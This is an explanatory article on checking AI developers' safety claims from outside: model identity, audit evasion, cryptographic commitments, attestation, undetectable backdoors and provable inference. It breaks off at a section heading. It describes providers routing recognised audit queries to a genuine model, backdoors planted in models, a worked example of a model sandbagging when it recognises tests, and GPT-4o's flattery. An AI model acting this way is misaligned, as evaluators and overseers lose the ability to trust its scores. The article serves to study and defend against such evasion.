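# AI oversight that does not depend on trusting the developer

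## Who is trusted for what when an AI system is overseen

Regulators, auditors, researchers and customers who oversee an AI system from outside want to know what it can do and whether its developer, the organisation that trained it, keeps its safety promises. Most of what they know comes from the developer, which writes the document describing the model, usually runs the safety tests or chooses who runs them, and has a large say in which results are reported. Researchers are increasingly looking for evidence that would be reliable even if the developer were mistaken or lying.

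Much of this work goes back to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020), a report with co-authors from OpenAI, Google, Intel and many universities. AI companies had by then published plenty of ethics principles, but outsiders had little means of telling whether anybody followed them. Brundage and colleagues proposed verifiable claims, which are falsifiable statements whose likelihood people can weigh with evidence and arguments. They drew a comparison with air travel, where passengers trust an aircraft maker because of the laws, institutions and technologies that surround it, and its publicity campaigns have little to do with that trust. They made ten recommendations covering institutions (such as outside audits), software (such as audit trails) and hardware (such as security features in AI chips). They used "verify" loosely, to mean making a claim more or less likely,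 and cautioned that some important claims cannot be verified at all. Later researchers have often sought stronger guarantees about narrower claims.

### The parties

A single answer from an AI service can depend on several organisations. The developer trained the model. The provider runs it and answers requests. The provider is often the developer, but it can be another company, as when Microsoft's Azure cloud serves OpenAI's models. A cloud operator may own the data centre the provider uses. A chip maker designed the processors, some of which hold secret keys used to certify what software they are running. If the system acts as an agent, carrying out tasks, a framework vendor supplies the software around the model that gives it instructions, passes on its tool calls (such as a request to search the web) and keeps the logs.

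The other side consists of the evaluator, who tests the model, and the verifier, meaning anyone who wants to check a claim without taking the claimant's word. An evaluator can be a verifier, but people who only read the evaluator's findings have to trust the evaluator too.

False statements can enter at any of these points. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) begins with a business that offers an agent online and advertises safety filters it may not be running. The customer could be misled even if the developer of the underlying model is honest.

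Suppose a lab both develops and provides an AI model, and announces that the version it now serves scored 12 per cent on an unpublished test of skill at cyberattacks. Under its own policy, the lab must use stronger safeguards if the score is 20 per cent or more. What would an outsider have to check before relying on that announcement?

### From weights to an answer

A language model consists mainly of weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. When the model receives a text, it computes a score, or logit, for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. If only three tokens were possible, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. In a step called sampling, the serving software picks one token at random according to these probabilities. It then adds the token to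 the text and repeats the process. The software generates its random picks from a number called the random seed, so the same seed should produce the same answer. In practice it may not, because chips that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different results. Two runs can therefore give different answers even when everyone is honest, so a verifier cannot treat a different answer alone as proof of cheating.

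Providers also change the weights themselves to save money. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 gigabytes at four. The result is nearly the same model and usually has the same name, but the only way to know whether its score on cyberattacks has changed is to test it again.

The system prompt is a standing instruction that the provider places ahead of whatever the user types. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) counts the weights as part of the model but not the system prompt, even though the prompt can greatly influence the output. The same goes for documents that the system looks up while answering. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, likewise distinguish the model from the system, which combines one or more models with other components such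 as a chat interface. Testing a model therefore does not necessarily test the product. A verifier usually cares about the whole serving configuration: weights, number format, system prompt, filters, sampling settings, tools and serving software.

How much of this a verifier can see depends on its access to the model. With black-box access, the verifier sends in text and reads the output. White-box access exposes the weights and the computations inside the model, and auditors call arrangements in between gray-box access. Some developers publish their weights, so anyone can run the model and read the full probability distribution over possible next tokens. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) makes this part of its definition of an open-weight model. But publishing the weights gives white-box access only to the published file. A customer who rents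 the same model from a hosting company has only black-box access and cannot see whether the company runs that file or a cheaper variant.

### Four claims in one announcement

The lab's sentence about its 12 per cent contains four separate claims, and each can fail while the other three hold.

The claim of **identity** is that the tested system is the one customers now reach. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, formalize this by treating a public model name *i* as a pointer that resolves to a configuration *r(i; c)* in a context *c*, such as a date, region or account type. The name is stable over a set of contexts *C* if it resolves to the same configuration in all of them. A safety claim is "bound" if the model name it uses resolves to a configuration and is stable over all the contexts in which people mean to rely on the claim. If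 the lab has since altered a filter or switched to quantized weights, the claim is no longer bound. It may still be true of the tested configuration, but nobody outside the lab can access that configuration to check.

A developer can also make the swap at the testing stage, by secretly submitting a weaker model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, covers techniques for catching this in its *Summary* (2026) of ways to verify international AI agreements.

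**Execution** concerns whether the test ran as described, with all the questions, the stated tools and number of attempts, and honest scoring. *Attestable Audits* (2025), a design for running safety tests inside protected hardware, separates this from identity. One of its security goals is that the signed result includes fingerprints of the model's weights and code, and another is that the result ties the output to an approved version of the audit. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) aims to hide the weights from the evaluator and the questions from the developer, since a developer who knew the questions could train the model to do badly on them. This is a good reason to leave the lab's test unpublished, unless the lab wrote it. In that case the lab already knows the questions, and secrecy only stops outsiders from reading them.

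The question of **substance** is what a score of 12 per cent means. The model may be unable to carry out cyberattacks, the evaluators may not have known how to draw the skill out, or the model may have been sandbagging, which means performing below its abilities on a test. Hardware and cryptography do little to help here. MIRI believes that the science of evaluation would remain immature even with secure tests and a solved identity problem, and that capabilities in 2026 were outpacing evaluators' ability to measure them. The same gap appears with safety cases, the structured arguments by which a developer tries to show that a system is acceptably safe. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that the right technology could probably show that a developer follows its safety case, but that somebody would still have to make sure the safety case is sound.

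The last question is **completeness**, or whether any other version of the model exists. The lab's announcement covered only the model it now serves. The lab could also have a stronger model in internal use, or a copy of the same model without its filters, and the announcement would still be true. Auditors would struggle to rule this out by examining what the lab hands over.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, expect that even an audit lasting months, with interviews and extensive internal documents, would miss undisclosed training runs and "shadow" systems. To verify that none exist, a verifier has to account for all the places where they might be, whereas the other three claims concern something the verifier can point to.

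### Fixing data in place

Attempts to check such claims often use cryptographic tools. The simplest is the hash, a short string of fixed length computed from a file of any size. The common SHA-256 method produces 64 characters whether the file contains one sentence or 140 gigabytes of weights. Changing a single weight produces an entirely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. If the lab publishes the hash of the weights it tested, an auditor who later receives a file of weights can compute its hash to check whether it is the same file. An auditor who can only send questions to the service cannot do this, because they have no file to hash.

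A digital signature ties a message to a key. The signer uses a private key that nobody else holds, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The services listed under *digital signature* in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, include proof of origin and proof that nobody has altered the data, but not proof that the data is true. If the lab signs a false score, the verifier can use the signature to confirm that the score came from the lab, but not to detect that it is false.

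A commitment fixes a piece of data without revealing it. The lab can hash its data together with a long random string, publish the hash, and disclose the data and the string later. Without the random string, a rival could work out data that has few possible values. If the data were a whole-number score between 0 and 100, for example, the rival could hash all 101 possibilities and compare the results with the published hash. If the lab commits to its weights and the evaluator commits to the questions before the test begins, neither can change them afterwards without detection.

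A lab can commit to a long record with a Merkle tree, which is built by hashing each entry and then repeatedly hashing the results in pairs until one value, the root, remains. The root serves as a commitment to the whole record. To show that a particular entry belongs to a log of a million, the lab needs to supply only about 20 hashes. This proves that the entry is in the log, but not that every event was logged. Similarly, a lab that commits to ten models can open the commitment for the most harmless one and not mention the others.

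A nonce is a value used only once. The verifier sends a fresh one and requires it in the signed reply, so a provider cannot pass off an old reply as a new one.

### Where the trust goes

This kind of oversight still requires some trust. Security engineers use the term "trusted computing base" for all the hardware and software that must work as intended for a guarantee to hold. Minimising trust mostly means shrinking that base or giving control of it to someone with less reason to lie.

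Attestation, in which hardware signs a report of the software loaded in a protected area, shifts some of the verifier's trust from the provider to the chip maker. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, writes in *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), its account of a meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers, that users must trust the hardware's designer and manufacturer and how they manage their keys, and that protection against sophisticated physical attacks is typically limited. Ristea and Mavroudis add that the provider must still set the system up correctly, and that attestation fails against a provider who controls the whole attestation infrastructure. Jin and colleagues use attestation to prove that a particular safety filter ran before an agent replied. A malicious business could still try to trick its own filter, so the customer can be confident that the filter ran but has very little assurance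 that the reply is safe.

Other schemes spread trust across a group. In *OVIG* (2026), a method for checking that a provider trained a model honestly, the provider posts commitments to a blockchain and a committee then checks randomly chosen stretches of the training. Its stated assumptions include that a majority of the committee is honest, that the boundary the checks rely on is calibrated honestly, and that participants act to maximise their expected payoff. It does not cover attacks that corrupt a majority. The scheme is a real improvement on one company's word if the committee members are independent of the company and of each other, but it adds little if they all depend on the company for contracts.

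Whether it is worth shifting trust from the developer to another party depends on who needs the oversight. A hospital buying an AI service may be content to rely on an American chip maker, but a government negotiating limits on AI with the United States probably would not be.

### Mistaken developers and dishonest ones

In April 2025 users noticed that OpenAI's GPT-4o had become oddly flattering. OpenAI traced the change to a training update that gave too much weight to users' short-term approval, and reversed it within four days. The model's name stayed the same throughout. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that researchers who had evaluated the model a few days earlier could not know whether their findings still applied. The problem does not require deception, because providers routinely adjust filters, try out versions on some of their users and move work between machines, and any of these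 changes can mean that a test result no longer describes the system in use.

Fairly simple checks are enough to detect changes that a provider makes to its AI service by accident. An outsider can ask the service the same questions every week and compare the answers statistically. One round may be inconclusive, but the evidence accumulates, and the provider has no reason to disguise an accidental change.

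A dishonest provider can learn the outsider's questions from public benchmarks or its own request logs, then tune the new configuration to answer them as the old one did. Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that no probing method can defeat a provider who has optimised against it, even with unlimited queries. Disguising the probes as ordinary traffic makes the provider's task harder, but a statistical comparison of answers still can't prove that the two configurations are identical.

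The same division applies to audits. Brundage and colleagues separate unintentional errors from fraud, and judge that lighter audits can find errors but are less likely to find fraud. The lightest audits typically last a few weeks, and the auditors largely take the company's statements at face value. At the next level, auditors rely more on direct evidence but still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them and that the areas they sample are representative. Brundage and colleagues judged that the heavier audits, which are meant to deal with deliberate deception, were not yet feasible in January 2026.

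An auditor looking for mistakes can sample whatever records are within reach, because mistakes don't change in response to an audit. A developer committing fraud can hide the evidence, so an auditor who suspects fraud has to take certain choices away from the developer, above all which records to open and when. That is why the committee in *OVIG* picks its samples only after the provider has posted its commitments. In the lab's case, repeating the cyberattack test through the public service might well expose a lab that had forgotten to retest after an update. But a dishonest lab that recognised the auditor's account could send those requests to the old model and pass.

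## Theory: what cannot be established from outside

A lab that recognises the auditor's account can pass any test the auditor sends, however well designed. Theorists have formalised this problem and several related ones, and have proved limits on what an outsider can learn by questioning a system or even by reading its weights. These proofs depend on assumptions, and a regulator with enough legal power could often make one of them false.

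### What a model name refers to

In ordinary software, a security notice lists the versions it affects. A version is a fixed file, so anyone can check whether the notice applies to their copy. For claims about a hosted AI service to work the same way, its public name would need what Ristea and Mavroudis call referential stability. They write this property as stable(*r*, *i*, *C*), where the resolution *r* maps the name *i* to a configuration and *C* is the set of contexts.

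An identifier's stability depends partly on how people use it. Git, which most programmers use to track changes to code, has several kinds of identifier. A commit identifier is a hash of the content, so it always refers to the same thing. A tag, which usually marks a release, is stable only by convention, because people can move or delete it. A branch name follows the newest version and is stable only for short periods. The public name of an AI model is much more like a branch name than a commit identifier, although people often cite it as if it were a commit identifier.

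When a model's name does not always refer to the same system, a safety claim that relies on the name is not tied to a particular system. An auditor who repeats the lab's test through the public service and gets 19 per cent, rather than the score the lab reported, cannot tell whether the lab reported a false score, the two tests used different methods, or the lab has changed the system since.

A claim can become unbound through routine drift, the ordinary changes that honest providers make. Even dated model names may not prevent this, since the configuration labels that OpenAI attaches to its answers changed often in spring 2026. Another cause is what Ristea and Mavroudis call a concealed update, in which the provider changes the system and tunes it to pass the questions the verifier is expected to ask.

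A hash of the whole configuration, attached to every answer in a way the provider could not forge, would deal with both. But only the provider can install that, so a verifier without the provider's cooperation has to infer the configuration from behaviour.

### Questions the provider recognises

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) treats the auditor's task as a statistical test. The provider is honest if, for every prompt that users might send, its answers follow the same probability distribution as those of the advertised model. The auditor sees only a finite sample of answers, and a dishonest provider can exploit that through what Cai and colleagues call benchmark evasion. The provider spots prompts that look like an audit and sends them to the genuine model, while most other users get a cheaper one.

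No finite list of questions can reveal that a provider has replaced a system if the provider recognises all of them. Let A be the system the auditor tested, B its replacement and Q the list of questions. The provider can build a third system that gives each possible answer to a question in Q with the same probability as A, and answers everything else as B does. The auditor will therefore clear the third system exactly as often as A, whatever rule they use to reach a verdict. Repeating the questions or analysing the answers more cleverly doesn't help.

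The auditor does much better if the provider cannot recognise the questions. Suppose the provider diverts a random share *p* of all requests to the cheaper model, and any check that is diverted exposes the diversion. A single check misses with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent checks all miss with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of detection is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Share of requests diverted | Checks for a 95% chance of detection | Checks for a 99% chance |
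|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Most auditors could run this many checks, but a clean result only puts an upper limit on the rate of diversion. After 299 checks without a diversion, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that the provider diverts less than 1 per cent of requests. On a service with a million requests a day, that still allows almost 10,000 diversions a day.

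The formula also overstates the auditor's chance of detection. A single answer from the cheaper model often looks like one from the genuine model. If a check exposes a diversion only one time in ten, an auditor facing a 1 per cent diversion needs 2,995 checks for a 95 per cent chance of detecting it, ten times as many as the formula gives. The auditor needs the same number if every check is perfect but the provider recognises nine in ten of them and uses the genuine model to answer those. If the provider recognises every check, the chance of detection is zero for any *n*.

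The third problem is that the provider may not decide separately for each request whether to divert it. It could instead always give the cheaper model to the same 1 per cent of its customers. An auditor with one account would then have a 1 per cent chance of being among them, however many questions it sent. To have a 95 per cent chance that at least one of its accounts was affected, the auditor would need 299 accounts that the provider could not link to one another.

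Ristea and Mavroudis suggest spreading the checks over different locations, accounts and patterns of use, and dividing the questions into a public set, which anyone can use to repeat the check, and a private set, which the auditor replaces over time. If only the private questions show a change, the provider has probably adapted to the public set. This seems practical for everyday questions, but it would be harder for the lab's test of cyberattack skill, since few ordinary customers send requests of that kind.

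### Passing an audit and then changing the model

A company can also behave well throughout an audit and change its model afterwards. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) studies this with the example of a lender whose model approves or rejects applicants. A regulator submits applications and uses the decisions to estimate demographic parity, the difference between two groups' approval rates. After the audit, the lender may switch to any model that gives the same decisions on those applications. Changing those decisions would be risky, because the regulator could resubmit the applications. Yan and Zhang call an audit manipulation-proof if its estimate stays within an error ε of the true value for every model the lender could switch to.

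They show with a simple example that this can take far more questions than measuring an honest lender. Suppose the lender always rejects one group, and the other group has *n* members. If the lender is honest, the regulator can estimate the gap to within 25 percentage points, with 90 per cent confidence, from a random sample of fixed size, however large *n* is. Now suppose the lender may be dishonest, and has rejected all of the half of the *n* members that the regulator checked. It could later approve everyone in the unchecked half, or nobody, so the gap could be anything from 0 to 50 points. To rule this out, the regulator must check a number of people proportional to *n*.

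The regulator can do better if it knows what kind of model the lender uses, because a simple rule cannot treat the unchecked applicants arbitrarily. Yan and Zhang describe a strategy that needs the fewest questions in the worst case, among strategies that make no random choices. They also prove that even approximating the number of questions it needs is computationally intractable, under a standard assumption in complexity theory. Their more practical strategy needs somewhat more questions and requires the regulator to train many models of the lender's type.

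Knowing the type of model helps an auditor less as models become more flexible. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) proves that if a model can fit any pattern of decisions, no way of choosing the questions beats choosing them at random. The gap between the two groups can run from −1 to +1, a range of width 2. Once the auditor has checked a share *a* of one group and *b* of the other, the gaps the company could still produce span a range of width 2 − (*a* + *b*), so checking a tenth of each group reduces the width only to 1.8. An auditor who does not know what type of model the company uses is in the same position.

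Godinot and colleagues also ran audits covering 10 per cent of the data on three datasets, with models ranging from simple linear rules to large collections of decision trees. More flexible models gave the company more room to manipulate the result, though much less so on the dataset that records whether defendants reoffended. Large language models are more flexible than any of these. The theorem covers only yes-or-no decisions about a finite population, but open-ended text is unlikely to be easier to audit.

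Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how far a company can widen the gap between two groups' approval rates when an auditor can check only a limited number of people. Let *N* be the number of people rejected in the favoured group plus the number approved in the other, since reversing those decisions would widen the gap. Let *B* be the number of people the auditor can check and *s*ₘₐₓ the size of the larger group. If *B* is smaller than *N*, a company whose model can fit any pattern can always widen the gap by at least (*N* − *B*)/*s*ₘₐₓ.

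For example, if a company approves 600 of 1,000 people in one group and 500 of 1,000 in another, the gap is 10 percentage points. *N* is the 400 rejections in the first group plus the 500 approvals in the second, or 900. Even if the auditor checks 200 people, chosen as well as possible, the company can widen the gap by 70 points, to 80. In the experiments by Verma and colleagues, companies limited to ordinary models widened the gap by less than the formula allows, but a larger audit never removed the problem entirely.

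These results all depend on the company being free to change its model after the audit. If it had to commit to its weights and prove that every later decision came from them, a modest random sample would be enough to estimate the gap. Godinot and colleagues hope their work will persuade regulators to demand more than black-box access.

A company that can tell the auditor from its users can deceive the auditor during the audit. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) points out that regulators usually have to notify a platform before auditing it, so the platform can give the auditor fair answers while treating its users as before. If the platform also knows which models the auditor would find plausible, it can answer from one that is fair, and the auditor cannot detect the deception by comparing the answers with those of a competent model. The proof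 is short, and its main premise is that the platform has this knowledge, as it would if the auditor relied on a public dataset.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose that auditors collect their own labelled examples and keep them private. The platform then has to guess how many answers it can alter before its errors on those examples reveal the manipulation. This limits how much unfairness it can hide, but a platform that needs to alter only a few answers may still go undetected.

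### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a verifier who has the weights can still sometimes be deceived, even though nobody can then swap the model or recognise the questions. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model with a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change any decision by altering the application very slightly. They proved two main theorems about whether the bank could detect the backdoor.

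In the first case, the bank can only submit applications and read the decisions. The theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Under that assumption, every training procedure can be altered to add a backdoor that no efficient test can detect from applications and decisions alone. Without the key, the bank could not feasibly find even one application on which the original and backdoored models differ. Digital signatures rest on the same assumption, so a verifier who rejects it must also reject the security of digital signatures.

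In the second theorem, the bank has all the weights and the training data. The theorem assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. Much of the encryption meant to withstand quantum computers relies on similar assumptions. Under this assumption, no efficient test can tell whether a model trained with a method called random Fourier features has a backdoor. Such models have a single layer of computation between input and output and are far simpler than a language model. Goldwasser and colleagues obtained a similar result for another kind of one-layer network under a different assumption.

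If the second theorem's assumption holds, no efficient inspection method works on every model. A regulator could then require developers to hand over weights for a general backdoor scan, but a clean result wouldn't prove that a model has no backdoor. Neither theorem is evidence that any model now in use has one.

The bank could instead try to control the training. In principle, the company could prove cryptographically that it followed an agreed procedure, but the proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, because tampering with those can be enough to plant a backdoor. Such a proof is less useful if the bank is paying for expertise as well as computing power, since there may be no agreed procedure to check. The bank could also train the model a little further, but Goldwasser and colleagues showed that some backdoors survive this unchanged. Adding random noise to each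 application can disable a backdoor if the bank knows roughly how large the secret alterations are, but a company that knows how much noise to expect can design the backdoor to withstand it.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) strengthens the negative result for a large class of deep feedforward networks, in which information passes through many layers in one direction. It shows that honest and backdoored models can have nearly the same probability distribution, even with every weight visible, so more computing power does not help the inspector. The 2022 theorems apply only to efficient tests. The new paper also uses a different type of backdoor, which lets its owner find very different inputs that the model maps to unusually similar outputs. Under a standard assumption about lattices, nobody else can feasibly find such inputs.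 The paper mentions an earlier method that covers some language models but describes it as far from practical.

A user may be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see. They build on a 1980s technique for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts whole numbers, with results that wrap around at some maximum as on a clock, and is wrong on a random 15 per cent of inputs. To add *x* and *y*, the user picks a random number *u*, has the program compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then has it add the two results. All three steps are right about 61 per cent of the time. If the user repeats this with many values of *u*, the most common result is almost certainly correct, and the user never needs to know which inputs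 the program gets wrong.

A similar idea applies to models whose correct answers are close to a linear function of the inputs. For each input, the user queries the suspect model at random points on a line through that input, calculates what the answer should be from the responses, and takes the median over several attempts. A backdoor that affects only rare inputs is unlikely to affect the result. The user doesn't need the weights or new training data, but small errors in the model can grow in proportion to the number of input variables. Other versions handle polynomial functions and shallow decision trees.

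The user does not have to trust the model's developer. The method requires the model to be accurate on average, which the user can test with a random sample, and for security it assumes only that the true answers follow a known, fairly simple pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that no such defence can work for every distribution of data. They present their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could one day protect real models. For now it is hard to see how it would apply to the lab's model, since a task with such a simple pattern would hardly need a large language model.

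### When the model recognises the test

Suppose the lab proves beyond doubt that it tested the weights it now serves, that the evaluator's code ran unaltered and that the scoring was honest. The 12 per cent figure could still mislead if the model can tell a test from ordinary use and behaves differently. The same weights then produce both behaviours, so the provider doesn't have to divert anything. The hash of the weights still matches, and any proof that those weights produced the answers is still valid.

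Suppose the model would succeed at 30 per cent of the cyberattack tasks in real use, well above the lab's threshold of 20 per cent. It recognises 72 per cent of the questions as a test and solves only 5 per cent of those, while solving the others at its usual rate. Its score is 0.72 × 5 + 0.28 × 30 = 12 per cent. If the evaluator adds thousands of similar questions, the estimate becomes more precise but still converges on 12 per cent.

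The International AI Safety Report 2026 found that models had begun to distinguish test settings from real deployment more often. A model that recognises a test may still do its best, so this does not show that any particular score is too low. But the evaluator can no longer assume that the model behaves the same way in use as in the test, however carefully the execution is checked. A dishonest developer could deliberately train the model to behave differently in tests, much like training in a backdoor. The difference could also arise unintentionally, and it would then mislead the developer as badly as the auditor.

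A model may recognise a test even when the provider does not. The provider can look at accounts, payment details and timing, whereas the model has only the text it receives and what its tools return. An evaluator who sends questions from 299 unlinked accounts may fool the provider, but the questions may still be obviously artificial to the model. Requests copied from real use would be harder to recognise as tests, but an evaluator would struggle to find enough of them for a rare and dangerous skill. Protected hardware can keep the questions from the developer, but the model still has to process them to answer.

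## Cryptographic proofs that a committed model produced an answer

Cryptographers have built systems that let a provider prove that a large language model's answer came from weights the provider committed to earlier. Such proofs would stop a lender, for example, from changing its model after an audit. The verifier can check the proof on an ordinary processor, without having the weights or trusting the provider's hardware. The main drawback is that making the proof takes far more computing than producing the answer.

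The provider first publishes a commitment to its weights. When a customer sends a prompt, the provider runs the model and keeps the intermediate results, known as the trace. The provider also commits to the trace, and random numbers then determine what the provider must show about it. The finished proof shows that the trace starts from the customer's prompt, uses the committed weights and ends in the answer the customer received. According to Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), such a proof could expose not only a dishonest developer but also a routing service that substitutes another model to save money, or an attacker who tampers with the answer on its way to the user.

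### Checking a matrix product without redoing it

Most of a language model's computation is multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. In the 1970s, the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check the product of two matrices that is much faster than multiplying them again.

Let A have the rows (2, 1) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 2) and (1, 6). Their product has the rows (11, 10) and (19, 30). Suppose a provider claims that the last entry is 31. The verifier picks two random numbers, say 3 and 7, and multiplies B by them:

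- 5 × 3 + 2 × 7 = 29
- 1 × 3 + 6 × 7 = 45

Multiplying A by 29 and 45 in the same way gives 103 and 267. Multiplying the provider's product by 3 and 7 should give the same numbers, but it gives 103 and 274, so the product is wrong.

If the verifier draws each number from two billion possibilities, a wrong product passes at most one time in two billion. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices the usual way takes about 69 billion individual multiplications, while the check takes about 50 million.

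The provider has to commit to its result before it learns the random numbers. If it knew in advance that the verifier would use 3 and 7, it could claim that the second row was (26, 27), which also gives 267. If no verifier is present to supply random numbers, the provider can derive them by hashing its own commitments, a technique called the Fiat–Shamir transform. It cannot choose the numbers, but it can change some irrelevant detail and hash again in the hope of getting numbers that let a false result pass. Designers have to make each attempt so unlikely to succeed that even an enormous number of attempts won't help.

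### Sumcheck

Freivalds' check requires the verifier to have both matrices, but a customer of a closed model has neither the weights nor the trace. Most recent systems therefore use sumcheck, a procedure that Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan published in 1992. It lets the verifier check a sum over a huge hidden table while looking up only one value.

For example, a provider might commit to the numbers 3, 5, 2 and 7 and claim that they add up to 17. Each number gets two coordinates, so that f(0,0) = 3, f(0,1) = 5, f(1,0) = 2 and f(1,1) = 7. The formula f(*x*, *y*) = 3 − *x* + 2*y* + 3*xy* gives these four values and also has a value at every other point.

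1. The provider adds f(*x*, 0) and f(*x*, 1) and sends the result, 8 + *x*. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1, which are 8 and 9, add up to 17. It then picks a random *x*, say 4, where the expression equals 12.
2. The provider sends f(4, *y*), which is −1 + 14*y*. Its values at 0 and 1 are −1 and 13, which add up to 12 as they should. The verifier picks a random *y*, say 5, and gets 69.
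3. The provider opens its commitment at the single point (4, 5), and the verifier confirms that the value there is 69.

A provider who claimed a total of 18 would have to send a different line in the first step, such as 8 + 2*x*. Two different lines cross at most once, and these cross at *x* = 0. At *x* = 4 the false line gives 16 instead of 12, so the provider has to justify another false number in the second step. Unless the verifier happens to pick a crossing point, the provider ends up claiming a false value at one point of the table, and checking that value against the commitment exposes it.

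A table of a million numbers needs only 20 rounds. Every entry in a matrix product is a sum of products, so the same method works for matrices, with curves in place of lines. It turns a claim about the whole product into claims about single points in the two matrices. The verifier works backwards through the layers of the model until the only claims left are about the prompt, which it knows, and the weights, which the provider has committed to. An ordinary Merkle tree can only open entries in the table, so these systems add a way to open points outside it, such as (4, 5). For steps that are not sums of products, the provider typically proves that each input-output pair appears in a public table.

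### What zero knowledge adds

Although the provider in the example never sent its four numbers, the verifier has learned that the first two add up to 8, the last two add up to 9, and four times the third minus three times the first is −1. A second proof with different random numbers would usually reveal all four of the provider's numbers.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system with the same weakness on a larger scale, where about 19,000 proofs would reveal a model's weights. That doesn't matter if the weights are already public. For closed models, developers need a zero-knowledge proof, which mixes fresh random numbers into the commitments and messages so that the verifier can still check the proof but learns nothing else about the weights.

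### The falling cost of proofs

zkLLM, which Sun, Li and Zhang published in 2024, took 986 seconds to commit to a model with 13 billion parameters and 803 seconds to prove one forward pass, meaning one run through all its layers. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, repeat an estimate that proving an answer of 2,000 tokens would take 18 days at that rate. The estimate assumes a separate proof for every token, which is too pessimistic, since a single pass can cover all the tokens of a finished answer. But the cost was still far too high for everyday use. Qu, Sun and colleagues, in *zkGPT*, later reduced the time for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to about 22 seconds.

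FlashProve, which Anthropic and academic collaborators released in November 2026, handles a much larger model, Llama 4 Maverick. The model has 400 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that proving takes 71 to 93 times as long as prefill, the time the model takes to read the same text in one pass. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives a range of 70 to 95. Generating text is several times slower than reading it, so proving time is a smaller multiple of the time taken to write an answer.

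FlashProve's proofs hide the weights and are about 19 megabytes, but Solberg points out that by default each one covers a single token, the model's top choice after a passage of 1,024 tokens. With an optional setting, FlashProve checks every token of a stored answer, though less strictly. It doesn't check random sampling, and if the provider cuts an answer short, the shortened version still passes as complete. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, calls the release "intermediate progress", which seems fair.

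Solberg's own system covers every token, the sampling and where the answer stops. On one graphics processor, it proved 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion parameters in 92.5 seconds, for about 6 cents. Across its tests, proving took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. The proof for those 4,096 tokens is about 140 megabytes, which would be impractical to send with every answer but is manageable for an auditor.

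Commercial products may follow. The start-up Attestable says it has made zero-knowledge proofs practical, but noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* notes that the company labels its speed figures alpha results.

Both FlashProve and Sable replace the original model with a version that uses only whole numbers, because these proofs need one exact answer and normal rounded arithmetic does not guarantee one. The provider has to serve the whole-number version, since a single different token can change the rest of the answer. In Solberg's tests on Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the two versions agreed on the most likely next token only 86 per cent of the time. On two newer models, the whole-number versions scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and arithmetic. An evaluator would still have to run safety tests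 on the whole-number version, as with any other quantized model.

### Proving what the provider already runs

Song, an independent researcher, designed FlashProve-Next for closed models that providers serve with their usual rounded arithmetic. The provider publishes an identifier that commits it to the weights, the number formats, any hidden system prompt, the sampling rule and a limit on the rounding error of each operation. While the model runs, added software records the numbers that enter and leave each block of computation. After the answer is finished, a separate program commits to these records, and a hash of the commitments and the answer determines which blocks and tokens the proof will check.

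For each chosen block, the proof recalculates the output from the recorded inputs and tests whether the recorded output is close enough. The test allows for some error because storing a number can change it slightly, by up to about 0.4 per cent in the common bf16 format. Errors do not build up from one check to the next, because every check starts from the recorded inputs. When Song tried checking whole layers instead, the permitted error became so large that the test was useless.

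In the first trials, on two small models, none of the 392,928 blocks from honest runs exceeded the limits. Later trials on five models, covering 1.85 million blocks, also produced no false rejections. When Song substituted another model or reduced the weights to 4 or 8 bits, the system classified all of the computation as bad.

Song describes the serving process as unmodified, but the provider must change two settings and use Song's sampling rule. With one of those settings left at its default in PyTorch, a widely used AI library, three-quarters of the results that Song checked from two of one model's operations broke the rounding limits. Changing both settings slowed serving by 1 to 3 per cent, and recording the data reduced the speed of a model with 4 billion parameters by a further 1 to 13 per cent.

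### Why half the computation can be wrong

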